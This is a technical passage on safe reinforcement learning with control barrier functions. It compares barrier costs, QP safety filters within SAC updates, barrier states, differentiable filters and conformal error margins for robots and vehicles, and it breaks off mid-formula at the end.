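The last step doesn't hold for every barrier, because the integral of an unbounded function can be finite. With the logarithmic barrier and κ = 5, a point moving at speed 1 from x = 0.9 into a wall at x = 1 accumulates a barrier cost of only about 0.08. With the barrier 0.01x²/(1 − x)², the same movement accumulates an infinite cost. A finite total cost rules out a collision at bounded speed if B grows at least as fast as 1/h near the boundary.

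This gap in the argument does not show that the optimal policy is unsafe. For dx/dt = u with the logarithmic barrier, as x approaches the wall, the optimal action still points away from it and grows without limit. But the guarantee then comes from solving that particular problem, not from the cost being finite.

### A separate safeguarding term

Cohen and Belta put a barrier in the cost in *Approximate Optimal Control for Safety Critical Systems with Control Barrier Functions* (2020). In *Safe Exploration in Model-based Reinforcement Learning using Control Barrier Functions* (2021), they object to using the value function to certify safety at all, mainly because safety then depends on the learning algorithm converging, and convergence depends on excitation conditions that nobody can verify in practice.

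They also point out that the approach assumes a continuously differentiable value function, which may not exist. For example, when a robot is directly behind an obstacle that blocks its goal, passing on the left and passing on the right have the same cost. The value function has a ridge along the line behind the obstacle, and its gradient jumps across it, so the formula for u_next gives no single answer there.

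Cohen and Belta therefore learn the policy for a cost without a barrier, and add a safety term to its action:

u = u_learned − c g(x)ᵀ∇B(x)ᵀ

where c is a positive gain and B = (1/h(x) − 1/h(0))². This B is zero at the origin and infinite on the boundary. For a wall at x = 1, with h = 1 − x, it is exactly the x²/(1 − x)² of the earlier example.

The proof considers dB/dt near the boundary. The safety term contributes a negative quantity proportional to the square of the gradient of B, while the contributions from the learned action and the system's own motion grow only in proportion to the gradient. The negative term therefore outweighs the others close enough to the boundary, however small c is. The learned weights only need to stay bounded, which the update rule enforces by projection. The safety term uses g but not f. The theorem also requires g to stay away from zero and the action to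 affect dh/dt directly near the boundary, so it doesn't cover a car whose barrier is its distance to a wall.

The theorem places no limit on the size of the action. The following table compares the optimal actions for dx/dt = u with those that result from adding the safety term to −x with c = 0.001:

| x | No barrier | Barrier in the cost | Separate safety term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.51 | −0.51 |
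| 0.8 | −0.8 | −0.89 | −1.0 |
| 0.9 | −0.9 | −1.27 | −2.7 |
| 0.95 | −0.95 | −2.12 | −16.2 |

Cohen and Belta acknowledge that a small c can require actions beyond what the actuators can deliver, yet they call the term minimally invasive. In this example, the term intervenes strongly even though −x already moves the state away from the wall. A QP filter would leave −x unchanged.

In one of their simulations, a two-dimensional system has to reach the origin without leaving a region bounded by a parabola. With the safety term, it arrived without a violation. The same learner without the term violated the constraint several times. When Cohen and Belta put the barrier in the cost instead, the system crossed the boundary early on and only later converged to a safe policy. (In this example g is zero along one line, so the run with the safety term is not strictly an instance of their theorem.)

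The comparison is less damaging to Marvi and Kiumarsi's algorithm than it looks. Cohen and Belta's learner applied its unfinished policy to the system, so the policy's mistakes affected the system during training. Marvi and Kiumarsi's algorithm collects data with a separate behaviour policy and applies the target policy only after training. That avoids this particular failure, provided a safe behaviour policy is available.

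Cohen and Belta separate exploration from execution differently. They estimate f while the system runs and use the estimate to evaluate the learned policy at nearby states the system has not visited. These simulated evaluations omit the safety term, so the learner can explore freely in the model while the real system stays protected.

Another simulation compares the learning policy with a fixed optimal linear controller, both with the safety term added, on a robot that has to pass a circular obstacle. Under both controllers, the robot first got stuck behind the obstacle. With the learning policy it escaped because the policy's weights kept changing, while with the fixed controller it stayed stuck. Once the weights stop changing, however, the learned policy is also a fixed continuous feedback, and no such feedback can avoid the obstacle and reach the goal from every starting point.

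### Filtering the exploratory actions

Marvi's dissertation later takes up the problem of the unsafe start for linear systems with unknown dynamics. A QP filter corrects the behaviour policy's noisy actions. Because the off-policy equation uses whatever action the system actually received, the filter is simply part of the behaviour policy and the equation needs no correction. (Discrete-time methods such as SAC have to decide which of the two actions to train on.)

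The method estimates the model used in the QP from current and stored data. It tightens the barrier condition by a bound on the estimation error, which shrinks exponentially once the data are rich enough. After training, the same QP also filters the final policy.

Marvi tested this on a simulated system with two states, each required to stay within an interval. With the filter, both states stayed within their limits even during the noisy phase. An ordinary off-policy learner with the same noise became unstable while collecting data. After Marvi reduced the noise by hand, the ordinary learner was stable but still violated the limits.

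The algorithm begins with a stabilising controller and a few initial actions that must already be safe (six for this system), and the tightened condition uses a bound on the initial model error. These requirements are modest for a system with two states, but someone has to meet them before the learner has any data. Marvi therefore overstates the guarantee by describing it as requiring no external knowledge of the risk, the dynamics or the environment.

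A filter and a barrier term can also work together during training. In *CBF-RL* (2025), the filter blocks unsafe actions while a reward term encourages the policy to propose actions that need no correction. The aim is a policy that behaves safely after the filter is removed. The tests include simulated humanoid robots that avoid obstacles and climb stairs.

### Building the barrier into the state

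Another way to handle a constraint is to change the coordinates so that the constraint disappears. Suppose x must stay between −1 and 1. The new variable

s = ln((1 + x)/(1 − x))

runs over all real numbers. It is 2.9 at x = 0.9 and 5.3 at x = 0.99, and it reaches infinity only at the limit itself. If dx/dt = u, then ds/dt = 2u/(1 − x²). An ordinary learner can work with s, and any policy that keeps s finite keeps x within its limits.

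Such barrier transformations treat each coordinate separately, so the safe set has to be a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each state variable. They cannot handle Cohen and Belta's parabola or circular obstacle. *Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Systems with Parametric Uncertainties* (2020) extends the technique to systems with unknown parameters but still requires a box-shaped safe set.

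*Safe Adaptive Feedback Control via Barrier States* (Satharasi, Ogri and colleagues, 2026) keeps the original coordinates and adds a barrier state z, so the safe set no longer has to be a box. The barrier state is a function of h that goes to infinity at the boundary, shifted so that it is zero at the origin. Its dynamics follow from those of x by the chain rule. The controller minimises a quadratic cost in x, z and u, and the system is safe as long as z stays finite.

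In the wall example, using 1/h for the barrier gives

z = 1/(1 − x) − 1 = x/(1 − x), with dz/dt = (1 + z)²u

If the cost of z is 0.01z², the total equals the augmented cost from before, and the optimal policy is the same. The learning problem changes, however, because the critic now receives z as an input. Even simple features of z grow without bound near the wall, which polynomials in x cannot do.

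Satharasi and colleagues present the barrier state as a way to fix weaknesses in earlier methods. They argue that barriers in the cost can restrict a system so much that it fails to reach its goal. They add that Cohen and Belta's stability result requires a bound on the gradient of B along the trajectory, which is hard to obtain near the boundary. They also note that QP filters can create unintended resting points.

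Their own method still needs the dynamics, because the equation for z contains f and g. They assume that the form of the dynamics is known and estimate the unknown parameters from a store of past data. A new sample replaces an old one only if it makes the store more informative, as measured by the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix built from the samples. The estimator then needs enough excitation only over a finite period, rather than for as long as the system runs.

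The differentiability objection applies here too. Satharasi and colleagues assume that an optimal solution exists and that its value function is continuously differentiable in x and z. But z is determined by x, so a robot directly behind an obstacle still has two equally good routes, and the value function still has a ridge between them.

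## Updating the critic and actor when a filter changes the actions

Each transition that SAC learns from holds only one action, whereas Marvi and Kiumarsi's off-policy equation can include more than one. When a filter replaces a nominal action, the designer therefore has to decide which of the two to record, and which to use when evaluating Q in the critic and actor updates.

For the point that moves by x′ = x + 0.1u towards a wall at x = 1, the largest allowed action at x = 0.8 with η = 0.2 is 0.4. The filter therefore replaces nominal actions of 0.7 and 1.0 with 0.4, and both lead to x = 0.84. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this action aliasing in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*. A filter that picks the nearest allowed action maps many disallowed actions to the same allowed one, so they all earn the same return.

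Aliasing does no harm if 0.4 is the best action. Suppose instead that the goal lies short of the wall, and that the true value of executing u at x = 0.8 is −(u − 0.2)². The best action is then 0.2, which the filter would allow. An actor that proposes 0.7 or 1.0 must learn to propose 0.2.

### The filter as part of the environment

The simplest design records the nominal action and leaves the learning algorithm alone. From the learner's side, the filter is just another part of the system's unknown dynamics. If u′ is a fresh draw from the actor at x′, τ is SAC's temperature, and Q̄ is the lower of the two critics' estimates (computed from slowly updated copies), the critic's target is

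y = r + γ[Q̄(x′, u′) − τ log π(u′|x′)]

The critic minimises (Q(x, u_nom) − y)², and the actor minimises

τ log π(u|x) − Q(x, u)

where u is a fresh nominal action. The target doesn't need to filter u′, because this Q already describes what happens when someone proposes u′ to a filtered system. Filtering it would not change the true value either, since u′ and its filtered version lead to the same next state.

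Kushwaha and Biron's paper on Koopman filters includes a proposition that such records are generally inconsistent because u_nom did not produce x′. This is true for the Q-function of the system without the filter, but when a fixed filter is treated as part of the system, u_nom does determine the distribution of x′ and the recursion is sound. The records become inaccurate when the filter changes during training. For example, if a better model later lets the filter allow an action of 0.6 at x = 0.8, proposing 1.0 will lead to 0.86, but the buffer will still hold transitions in which it led to 0.84.

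Even with a fixed filter, the critic is flat over the blocked actions. In the example, Q is −0.04 at every proposal of 0.4 or more. Its slope at 0.7 is zero, so a deterministic actor that proposes 0.7 gets no gradient toward a smaller proposal.

SAC's randomness helps somewhat. If the actor's proposals at x = 0.8 are normally distributed with a mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.2, about 7% of them fall below 0.4, where Q has a slope. If the mean is 1.0, only about 0.14% do. For the other proposals, the entropy bonus is the only part of the loss that varies, and it rewards the actor for spreading its proposals over actions that will never reach the system.

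Markgraf and colleagues point out that a critic's errors can also help, because a neural network tends to round off the corner at 0.4, which leaves some slope on the blocked side. Emam and colleagues argue that the same corner can be a drawback, because the filter's output can change sharply near unsafe states and a critic that has to learn those changes as if they were part of the physics may learn slowly.

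The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty w‖u_nom − u_exec‖², with weight w, from the reward. With w = 1, the penalty is 0.36 for proposing 1.0 and 0.09 for proposing 0.7, so the critic is no longer flat across these actions. Markgraf and colleagues report that agents with such proportional penalties have often outperformed agents with a constant penalty or none, including in experiments with real quadrotors.

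The penalty also changes the objective. The critic's value estimates include discounted future penalties, so actions that lead to states where the filter will intervene receive lower values. A stochastic actor near the boundary often triggers the filter even if its mean action is allowed, so a large w can keep the actor away from useful states there.

### A critic trained on executed actions

The alternative is to record the executed action. The transition (0.8, 0.4, r, 0.84) is a fact about the system, and it stays true however the filter changes. If Φ(x, u) is the filter's output in state x for the proposal u, the target becomes

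y = r + γ[Q̄(x′, Φ(x′, u′)) − τ log π(u′|x′)]

and the critic minimises (Q(x, u_exec) − y)². The filter inside the target is now essential. At x′ = 0.84 the largest allowed action is 0.32, so if the actor proposes 1.0 there, the point will move to 0.872. A target that used Q̄(0.84, 1.0) would instead evaluate a jump to 0.94, which will never happen, and the recursion would pass the error back to earlier states. Filtering the next action means solving one QP for every transition in the batch, although the closed form makes this cheap when there is a single constraint.

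This critic has no data at blocked actions. If the designer leaves the actor's loss as it was,

τ log π(u|x) − Q(x, u)

the actor evaluates Q at its own nominal actions, and at x = 0.8 the buffer contains nothing above 0.4. The critic's value at 1.0 is an extrapolation from smaller actions and from other states (at x = 0.3, for example, the filter allows 1.0). If the task rewards moving right, the extrapolated value probably keeps rising beyond 0.4, and the actor follows it to ever larger proposals.

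An ordinary off-policy learner that collects its own data corrects such errors by trying the overrated action, getting a lower return than predicted and lowering its estimate. Here the filter blocks that action, so the learner never corrects the estimate. Offline learning has a similar problem, since an actor there can also exploit errors at actions the dataset doesn't contain.

Kushwaha and Biron's Koopman method stores both the nominal and executed actions in its buffer. It trains the critic on the executed action and filters the next action in the target, but the actor's loss evaluates Q at the nominal action, where the critic may lack data. Only an added penalty for proposed actions that break the barrier condition keeps the actor near the region the data covers.

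*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set* (2020) concludes that filtering is detrimental in Q-learning, where there is no separate actor and the policy simply picks the action with the highest Q. It recommends optimising Q directly over the allowed actions. The difference shows up once the action has two components. Let the constraint be u₁ ≤ 0.4 and let

Q = −(u₁ − 1)² − (u₂ − u₁)²

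Without restrictions, Q is highest at (1, 1). The filter moves this action to the nearest allowed one, (0.4, 1), where Q is −0.72, but the best allowed action is (0.4, 0.4), where Q is −0.36.

### Differentiating through the filter

An actor can avoid querying the critic where it has no data by evaluating Q at the filtered proposal. The critic's loss and target stay as in the previous design, and the actor minimises

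τ log π(u|x) − Q(x, Φ(x, u))

Training the actor now requires the derivative of Φ with respect to u. With one constraint a·u ≥ b, the closed form from the filter's derivation gives it directly. Where the filter leaves the proposal alone, the derivative is the identity matrix I. Where the constraint is active, Φ(x, u) = u + a(b − a·u)/‖a‖², and the derivative is

I − aaᵀ/‖a‖²

This matrix removes the gradient's component along a and keeps the rest. For filters with several constraints, software differentiates the QP's optimality conditions, which requires solving one linear system per QP.

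In the two-component example, a is (−1, 0) and the matrix keeps only the second component. Suppose the actor proposes (1, 1), so the filter executes (0.4, 1). The gradient of Q there is (2.4, −1.2), but only (0, −1.2) reaches the actor. The actor lowers its second component until it proposes (1, 0.4), which the filter changes to (0.4, 0.4), the best allowed action. Losing the gradient's first component didn't matter because the optimum lies on the boundary.

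Replacing (u₁ − 1)² with (u₁ − 0.2)² moves the optimum to (0.2, 0.2), inside the allowed set, but the actor still ends at (1, 0.4). Its first component never changes, because no gradient for that component passes through the filter.

In one dimension, the matrix is zero. At x = 0.8, raising the proposal from 0.7 to 1.0 leaves the executed action at 0.4, so the filter's derivative is zero for every proposal above 0.4. In two dimensions, two independent active constraints also make the matrix zero. Markgraf and colleagues note that this loss of gradient is exact, whereas the flatness in the environment design depends on how well the critic has learned. *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains the policy with the reward gradient taken through the system's dynamics, and the filter's derivative multiplies that gradient too.

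A filter with a squared slack penalty lets some gradient through. In the wall example with a slack weight of 100, the executed action rises by a third of any increase in the proposed action, but the same softness let the point cross the wall on the fifth step. At a weight of 10,000, the executed action rises by only about 0.005 of the increase.

Markgraf and colleagues compared placing the filter in the environment with using a differentiable filter on a simulated quadrotor. They fixed one state, trained a critic on random actions and took 50 gradient steps. Without a filter, the actor reached the best action, which was also safe. With the filter in the environment, the actor's proposed actions stayed outside the allowed set, and filtering them would not have produced the best allowed action. With a differentiable filter, the actor also missed the optimum.

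They also prove that, under mild assumptions, the best achievable return is the same whether the filter belongs to the environment or to the policy. For on-policy algorithms such as A2C, which learn the value of states rather than of actions, even the parameter updates are identical. The choice matters more for algorithms that learn Q(x, u). Their theory does not cover SAC, but SAC also updates its actor using the gradient of Q, so the arguments about lost gradients apply to it too.

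In their experiments, aliasing did more damage when the gradient passed through the filter than when the filter was treated as part of the environment. With remedies, the differentiable filter could match or outperform an environment filter with a reward penalty. One remedy adds the distance between the proposed and executed actions to the actor's loss. They also propose training a second critic on future penalties and evaluating it at the proposed actions, which works much like a reward penalty.

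A designer can also avoid the nearest-point filter. *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* tests projection to the boundary alongside a ray mask, which moves actions along a line towards a central safe action. For the point, one could map the range from −2 to 2 linearly onto the range from −2 to 0.4, which would make the derivative 0.6 for every proposal. However, this mapping would also alter proposals that were already safe.

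### The entropy of an action that the filter may replace

SAC's entropy bonus needs the logarithm of the action's probability density. Nominal actions have a density because the actor draws them from a smooth distribution. When that distribution is centred on 0.7 with a standard deviation of 0.2, the filter replaces about 93% of the nominal actions with exactly 0.4. The executed actions therefore have a point mass at 0.4, which a continuous density can't represent.

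That is why the losses above all contain log π(u|x) at the nominal action. The substitution is valid for the return because the executed action is a function of the state and the nominal action, so averaging over nominal actions gives every executed action the right weight. Markgraf and colleagues cite *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set* for the result that multiplying the value of the executed action by the gradient of log π at the nominal action gives an unbiased policy gradient.

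When a filter changes the actions, the entropy term measures how varied the actor's proposals are, even though the system may receive the same action nearly every time. High entropy near the boundary of the safe set is therefore poor evidence of exploration. SAC's automatic temperature adjustment has the same limitation, because the actor can reach the target entropy through variation that the filter then removes.

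### From a learned compensator to a differentiable filter

In 2019, Cheng and colleagues identified a mismatch between the action taken after filtering and the action used in the update. If the actor proposes driving into an obstacle and the filter steers around it, the next update should start from the avoiding manoeuvre, but an ordinary algorithm starts from the proposed collision course.

Their solution was to make each correction part of the next policy. In the wall example, the actor proposes 1.0 and the filter adds −0.6. In the next round, the policy adds −0.6 to the actor's output before the filter sees it, so exploration takes place around 0.4. Doing this exactly means keeping every earlier actor and solving a QP for each, so Cheng and colleagues trained a neural network, the compensator, to reproduce the accumulated corrections. The executed action is then

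u = u_actor + u_compensator + u_filter

The filter still acts last, so a poor compensator cannot invalidate the safety argument. But the approximation loses the performance guarantee proved for the exact version with TRPO, an on-policy algorithm. The compensator also receives only the state, so if the actor later proposes 0 at x = 0.8, it still adds −0.6 until it is retrained.

They tested the design on a simulated pendulum that had to stay within 1 radian of upright, using a nominal model whose mass and length were 40% too large. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that also estimates its own error, learned the difference between the nominal model and the true dynamics. With the filter and compensator, the pendulum never left the safe set under either TRPO or the off-policy algorithm DDPG, and both algorithms learned faster than their unfiltered versions. The filter had to hold the pendulum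 at the edge of the safe set under the first policy, but made no correction under the last.

In their second test, the learner drove the fourth of five simulated cars and had to save fuel while staying at least 2 metres from its neighbours. The learners with the filter had no safety violations, while nearly all trials without it ended in collisions. DDPG with the filter kept the car safe but never found a good policy.

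Emam and colleagues argued in 2021 that the compensator is an approximation that can mislead the learner, and that Cheng and colleagues' losses don't account for the filter's corrections. They combined SAC with a differentiable filter, training the critic on the executed actions and the actor by differentiating through the filter's QP. They compared this method with SAC plus an ordinary filter, with and without a compensator, over ten runs each. Another variant also trained on short trajectories generated with the learned dynamics.

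The first task was to steer a simulated wheeled robot past circular obstacles. All methods found good policies, and without artificial data the differentiable filter did only slightly better. The second was a car-following task like that of Cheng and colleagues. Both versions with the differentiable filter learned much faster, and SAC with the ordinary filter failed to learn a meaningful policy in several runs. No method violated a constraint in any run. Emam and colleagues attribute the difference between the tasks to the filter, which behaves smoothly around circular obstacles but can require sudden braking or acceleration in traffic.

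In the car-following task, the action is a single number, the acceleration of one car, so the derivative through the filter is zero whenever a barrier constraint is active, apart from a small term due to the slack. Gradients through an active constraint therefore can't explain much of the improvement. The improvement more likely comes from the other part of the change, in which the critic learns from executed actions and the actor evaluates Q only at actions the filter would allow.

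A critic trained with a filter also absorbs the obstacles of its training environment. It assigns low values to the states around them, which is unhelpful if the obstacles later move. Emam and colleagues' modular variant keeps the executed action in the critic's loss but leaves the next action unfiltered:

y = r + γ[Q̄(x′, u′) − τ log π(u′|x′)]

The actor's loss also goes back to using nominal actions. The critic then estimates the value of the task as if no obstacles would interfere after the current step. The filter keeps running during training, so safety doesn't change.

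Each policy ran without further training on 200 new layouts, with the filter adapted to the new constraints. The table gives the share of layouts in which the robot reached its goal.

| Training method | Wheeled robot | Simulated quadcopter |
|---|---|---|
| SAC in an empty environment | 81% | 87% |
| SAC with modular targets | 63% | 69% |
| SAC with a differentiable filter | 17% | 52% |
| Ordinary-filter baseline | 21% | 34% |

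Filtering the next action is right if the same constraints will apply at deployment, but not if they will change. The modular variant queries the critic at actions that the filter blocked, for which the buffer has no data. It probably worked anyway because the robots could execute similar actions in open space, and the critic generalised from those.

### The barrier condition in the actor's loss

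A designer can also train the actor to satisfy the barrier condition unaided. The loss gains a term that grows with the violation

max(0, (1 − η)h(x) − h(x̂′))

where x̂′ is the next state that a model predicts for the actor's current proposal. The replay buffer supplies only the states, because the stored actions came from older policies and their violations say little about the current one. This makes the method off-policy in its data but dependent on a model.

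At x = 0.8, the violation is 0.1u − 0.04 for any proposal u above the limit, so its slope is nonzero at every blocked proposal. The slope of a penalty on this violation depends on the penalty's form. The table compares the slopes of three penalties, each with weight 1, at three proposals.

| Penalty | At 0.41 | At 0.7 | At 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared distance to the executed action | 0.02 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
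| Squared barrier violation | 0.0002 | 0.006 | 0.012 |
| Barrier violation, not squared | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Both squared penalties shrink as the proposal nears 0.4. If the critic is flat on the blocked side, a deterministic actor can approach the limit without ever getting below it, where the gradient of Q would move it toward 0.2. Markgraf and colleagues show an example in which an actor with a distance penalty stops at the boundary in this way. The barrier penalties are also weak here because they measure the loss of margin in h, and in one step an action changes h by only a tenth of the action's size. A weight that works for one system may therefore have no effect in another.

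Kushwaha and Biron penalize the squared violation with weight 1. On a cart-pole that had to follow a moving reference, the trained actor needed the filter in only about 0.02% of steps. On a simulated running robot with a speed limit, the average return fell from 7,741 for unfiltered SAC to 2,290, and the robot still broke the limit in 83% of steps. Kushwaha and Biron attribute the lost return to the penalty, which kept discouraging speed even though the filter made little difference.

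Zhao, Gatsis and Papachristodoulou (2023), in *Stable and Safe Reinforcement Learning via a Barrier-Lyapunov Actor-Critic Approach*, adjust the weights automatically. For each barrier, let V be the average violation over a batch of replayed states. The actor's loss is SAC's plus

λV + ½ρV²

where λ is a multiplier and ρ a second weight. This is an augmented Lagrangian, a standard way to solve constrained optimisation problems. After each update λ grows in proportion to V, and ρ grows by a fixed factor. The term λV keeps its slope near the boundary, which a purely squared penalty lacks. Because V can't be negative, neither weight ever falls, so large violations early in training leave a permanently strong penalty.

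V counts only violations, so margins in safe states can't offset them. But because V is averaged over the batch, it can be small even when one state has a serious violation. If a single state in a batch of 100 has a violation of 0.06, V is only 0.0006. The loss doesn't prevent the actor from executing an unsafe action in that state.

The method also imposes a stability condition. A second critic estimates the future distance from the target, and its value has to shrink at a set rate. This makes the critic a control Lyapunov function, the counterpart of a barrier function used for reaching a target instead of staying safe. The stability and safety conditions can conflict, for example when a robot's target lies behind an obstacle, and the learned controller can then get stuck.

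A backup controller handles such cases. It is a QP with barrier constraints and slack, and it also uses the gradient of the second critic to limit drift from the goal. In the navigation task, it takes over when the robot is trapped, uses the largest allowable action as its nominal action, and returns control once the robot has moved far enough away or a time limit expires. The published algorithm doesn't store transitions or update the networks while the backup is running, so there is no need to choose which action to record.

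Over ten runs on simulated navigation and car-following, the method earned higher returns, with far fewer violations, than four constrained learners that used no barrier. In car-following, it had some violations at the start because the learned controller acts without a filter until a task-specific rule calls the backup, but they fell quickly to zero and stayed there. The comparison favours the method in one respect, because its barrier terms use a model of the system and hand-written functions h. Zhao, Gatsis and Papachristodoulou acknowledge that they tested only barriers of relative degree one.

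One reason to train the controller is that a filter that corrects each action separately can make the motion jerky. Some work still builds filters into the learner. For example, *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) uses a differentiable filter whose barrier is a learned critic.

### Removing the filter after training

*CBF-RL* measures what an actor has learned from its filter by taking the filter away. It learns on-policy, with PPO, so it has no replay buffer of old transitions. During training a closed-form filter corrects every action, and the reward gains

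min(a·u_nom − b, 0) + exp(−‖u_nom − u_exec‖²/σ²) − 1

The first term penalizes breaking the barrier condition, and the second penalizes the size of the correction. With σ = 0.5 from the navigation test and the continuous-time rule u ≤ 2(1 − x) from the wall example, the total penalty at x = 0.8 would be about 0.60 for a proposal of 0.7 and about 1.36 for a proposal of 1.0. The second term can't exceed 1, so it doesn't outweigh the rest of the reward when a proposal is far from safe, while the first term keeps growing at the same rate as the violation increases.

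The navigation test placed a simulated robot among random obstacles. The table gives the share of 1,000 test environments in which the robot reached its goal.

| Training | With the filter at deployment | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and barrier reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Barrier reward only | not reported | 91.9% |
| Neither | not reported | 51.4% |

Once the filter was removed for deployment, the policy trained with the filter alone did worse than a policy trained without one. It had received no penalty for proposing unsafe actions during training, because the filter corrected them before they caused a collision, so it still proposed them at deployment and the robot carried them out.

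Most of the safe behaviour that remained after the filter was removed seems to have come from the reward. The gap between 92.7% and 91.9% is within the sampling error for 1,000 environments. The filter prevented violations during training and sped up learning. It may also have made the policy more robust. With random disturbances added to the robot's motion and no filter, the combined method reached 91.7% and the reward alone reached 87.6%.

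In the same study, Yang, Werner and colleagues trained a policy in simulation and ran it without a filter on a real humanoid robot, a Unitree G1. They argue that noisy measurements and limited computing power make a filter hard to run on such a robot. The robot walked around obstacles even when its operator commanded it to walk into them, and it climbed stairs 0.3 metres high, on which a policy trained without the barrier terms stumbled. However, the invariance proof doesn't cover this robot, because no filter checks its actions. In the navigation test, a policy trained the same way failed in about 7% of environments when run without its filter.

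An off-policy learner could use the same combination, but it would have to store both the nominal and executed actions. The critic of the bare system needs the executed action, and the penalty needs both. If the filter changes during training, the learner should also recompute the penalty from the stored state and nominal action, because the old value was computed with the previous filter.

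## Keeping the guarantee when the dynamics are uncertain

A safety filter predicts the next state with a model, so an error in the model can let through an action that breaks the barrier condition on the real system. Suppose that the point approaching the wall also receives a small push w that the model leaves out:

x′ = x + 0.1u + w, with w between −0.01 and 0.01

At x = 0.8 and η = 0.2, the ordinary filter allows an action of 0.4. If each step also pushes the point 0.01 towards the wall and the policy keeps proposing 1.0, the point crosses the wall on the eighth step and eventually settles 0.05 beyond it.

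The remedy is a margin. Let x̂′ be the predicted next state, and let ρ be the largest possible difference between h(x′) and h(x̂′). The filter then requires

h(x̂′) ≥ (1 − η)h(x) + ρ

The true value of h at the next state is at most ρ below the predicted value, so any action that meets the tightened condition also meets the original one, h(x′) ≥ (1 − η)h(x). A robust CBF is a function h for which every safe state has an allowed action that meets the tightened condition. In the wall example, ρ is 0.01 and the bound becomes u ≤ 2(1 − x) − 0.1, so the largest allowed action at x = 0.8 falls from 0.4 to 0.3.

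The margin leaves some safe space unused. If nothing ever pushes the point, it now stops at 0.95, a distance of ρ/η from the wall. At η = 0.05, the same model error would increase that distance to 0.2. The margin also requires stronger actuators, because a point at the wall must now be able to retreat at 0.1 or faster, where before it only had to stop.

All of this requires a value for ρ, and someone who doesn't know the dynamics exactly has to estimate it from data.

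### Gaussian-process intervals

Besides its mean prediction, a Gaussian process gives a standard deviation, which is small near the data and grows away from them. Emam and colleagues use this to set the margin in the filter that they combine with SAC. They write the dynamics as

dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u + d(x)

where d is an unknown disturbance. For each recorded transition they subtract the model's prediction from the measured motion, and they fit one Gaussian process per state variable to the differences. The filter assumes that each component of d(x) lies within k standard deviations of its mean, and it enforces the barrier condition for the worst disturbance in the resulting box. Since dh/dt is linear in d, the worst disturbance is at a corner of the box. The margin doesn't depend on u, so the filter remains a QP.

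For the point, let dx/dt = u + d, and suppose the Gaussian process predicts a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.02 for d at x = 0.8. With k = 2, the disturbance lies between 0.01 and 0.09, and the continuous-time bound on u falls from 0.4 to 0.31. If more data reduce the standard deviation to 0.005, the bound rises to 0.34. The filter's safety margin therefore shrinks only where the system has already been.

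As Emam and colleagues note, the guarantee covers only disturbances within the estimated set. The 95.5% confidence they give for k = 2 applies to one component at one point. With six state variables and independent errors, all six intervals would contain the true values simultaneously only about 76% of the time.

Their disturbance also depends only on the state. This was true in the wheeled-robot simulation, where the unknown term imitated a slope and depended only on the robot's heading. But if a motor delivers 90% of the force it should, the error is proportional to the action. The error in a given state then varies with the policy, so a Gaussian process fitted to an early policy's data can give a later policy's filter inaccurate estimates.

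### A quantile of held-out errors

Kushwaha and Biron set the margin of their Koopman filter by counting past prediction errors. Their method, Robust Koopman-CBF SAC, prepares the filter before training begins:

1. Collect 10,000 transitions with random actions.
2. Compute the lifted coordinates z, which are the original coordinates plus 32 bump-shaped functions centred on clusters of the data.
3. Fit matrices A and B by regularised least squares so that z′ ≈ Az + Bu.
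4. Write each barrier as h = c·z + q.
5. On 2,000 held-out transitions, compute the error |c·(z′ − Az − Bu)|, and set ρ to its 95th percentile.

Only the part of the error that affects h enters the margin. If the model predicts the bump functions badly but the position well, a position barrier still gets a small ρ. On the other hand, the absolute value also counts errors that make h larger than predicted, which are harmless. (A designer could replace the quantile with the CVaR of the error, the average of its worst values.)

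The QP then filters every action during training, with η = 0.9 and a squared slack penalty of weight 10,000.

The main theorem guarantees that a system starting in the safe set stays there if, at every step, the error in h is at most ρ and the QP has a solution without slack. A separate assumption is that the lifted barrier's safe set lies inside the physical one. The filter measures the state again at each step, so prediction errors don't accumulate.

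Another theorem gives the probability that ρ covers the next error. It uses split conformal prediction, which needs no assumption about the shape of the error distribution. It does need the new error and the N held-out errors to be exchangeable, meaning that any ordering of them is equally likely. The new error then has an equal chance of taking each of the N + 1 ranks. If ρ is the kth smallest held-out error, with

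k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉

the new error is at most ρ with probability at least 1 − α. For N = 2,000 and α = 0.05, k is 1,901.

### From one step to a whole episode

That probability applies to one barrier at one step. If the error exceeds the margin on 5% of steps, this happens an average of 50 times per barrier in a 1,000-step episode. Many of these errors are harmless because h is often large enough to absorb the excess, but the theorem no longer rules out a violation.

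To cover a whole episode, Kushwaha and Biron add up the failure probabilities of all steps and barriers (a union bound). With 1,000 steps, 2 barriers and a total failure budget of 2%, each check may fail with probability

0.02/(1,000 × 2) = 0.00001

The required rank is then ⌈2,001 × 0.99999⌉ = 2,001. There are only 2,000 held-out errors, so none has that rank, and the method sets ρ to infinity.

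This makes the constraint impossible to satisfy, although Kushwaha and Biron write that it becomes trivially satisfied. The predicted h would have to be infinite, and no action can achieve that. Adding slack doesn't help, since the slack would have to be infinite too.

A finite margin here requires a calibration set of at least 99,999 errors, and with exactly that many, ρ is the largest of them. With 2,000 errors and two barriers, a 2% budget lasts only 20 steps.

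Scoring whole episodes needs far fewer samples. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates*, take the largest model error along a trajectory as one score. In continuous time their filter requires

∇h·f̂(x, u) ≥ −γh(x) + ‖∇h(x)‖r

where f̂ is the model's prediction of dx/dt, γ is a positive constant and r bounds the size of its error. If r covers a trajectory's score, it covers every instant and every barrier along that trajectory. For a 2% failure probability, 49 independent calibration episodes are enough to give a finite r, the largest of the 49 scores. That is still 49,000 steps of data, and r must cover the worst moment of nearly every episode, so it can be much larger than a typical error.

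A union bound also ignores how far the system starts from the boundary. Kaypak and colleagues use this distance in their bound for random dynamics, where the barrier condition holds on average: the expected next value of h is at least (1 − η)h(x). Let σ bound the standard deviation of the next h, and let δ be the furthest it can fall below its expected value. The probability of leaving the safe set within K steps is then at most

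(s/(m + s))^(m+s) · e^m

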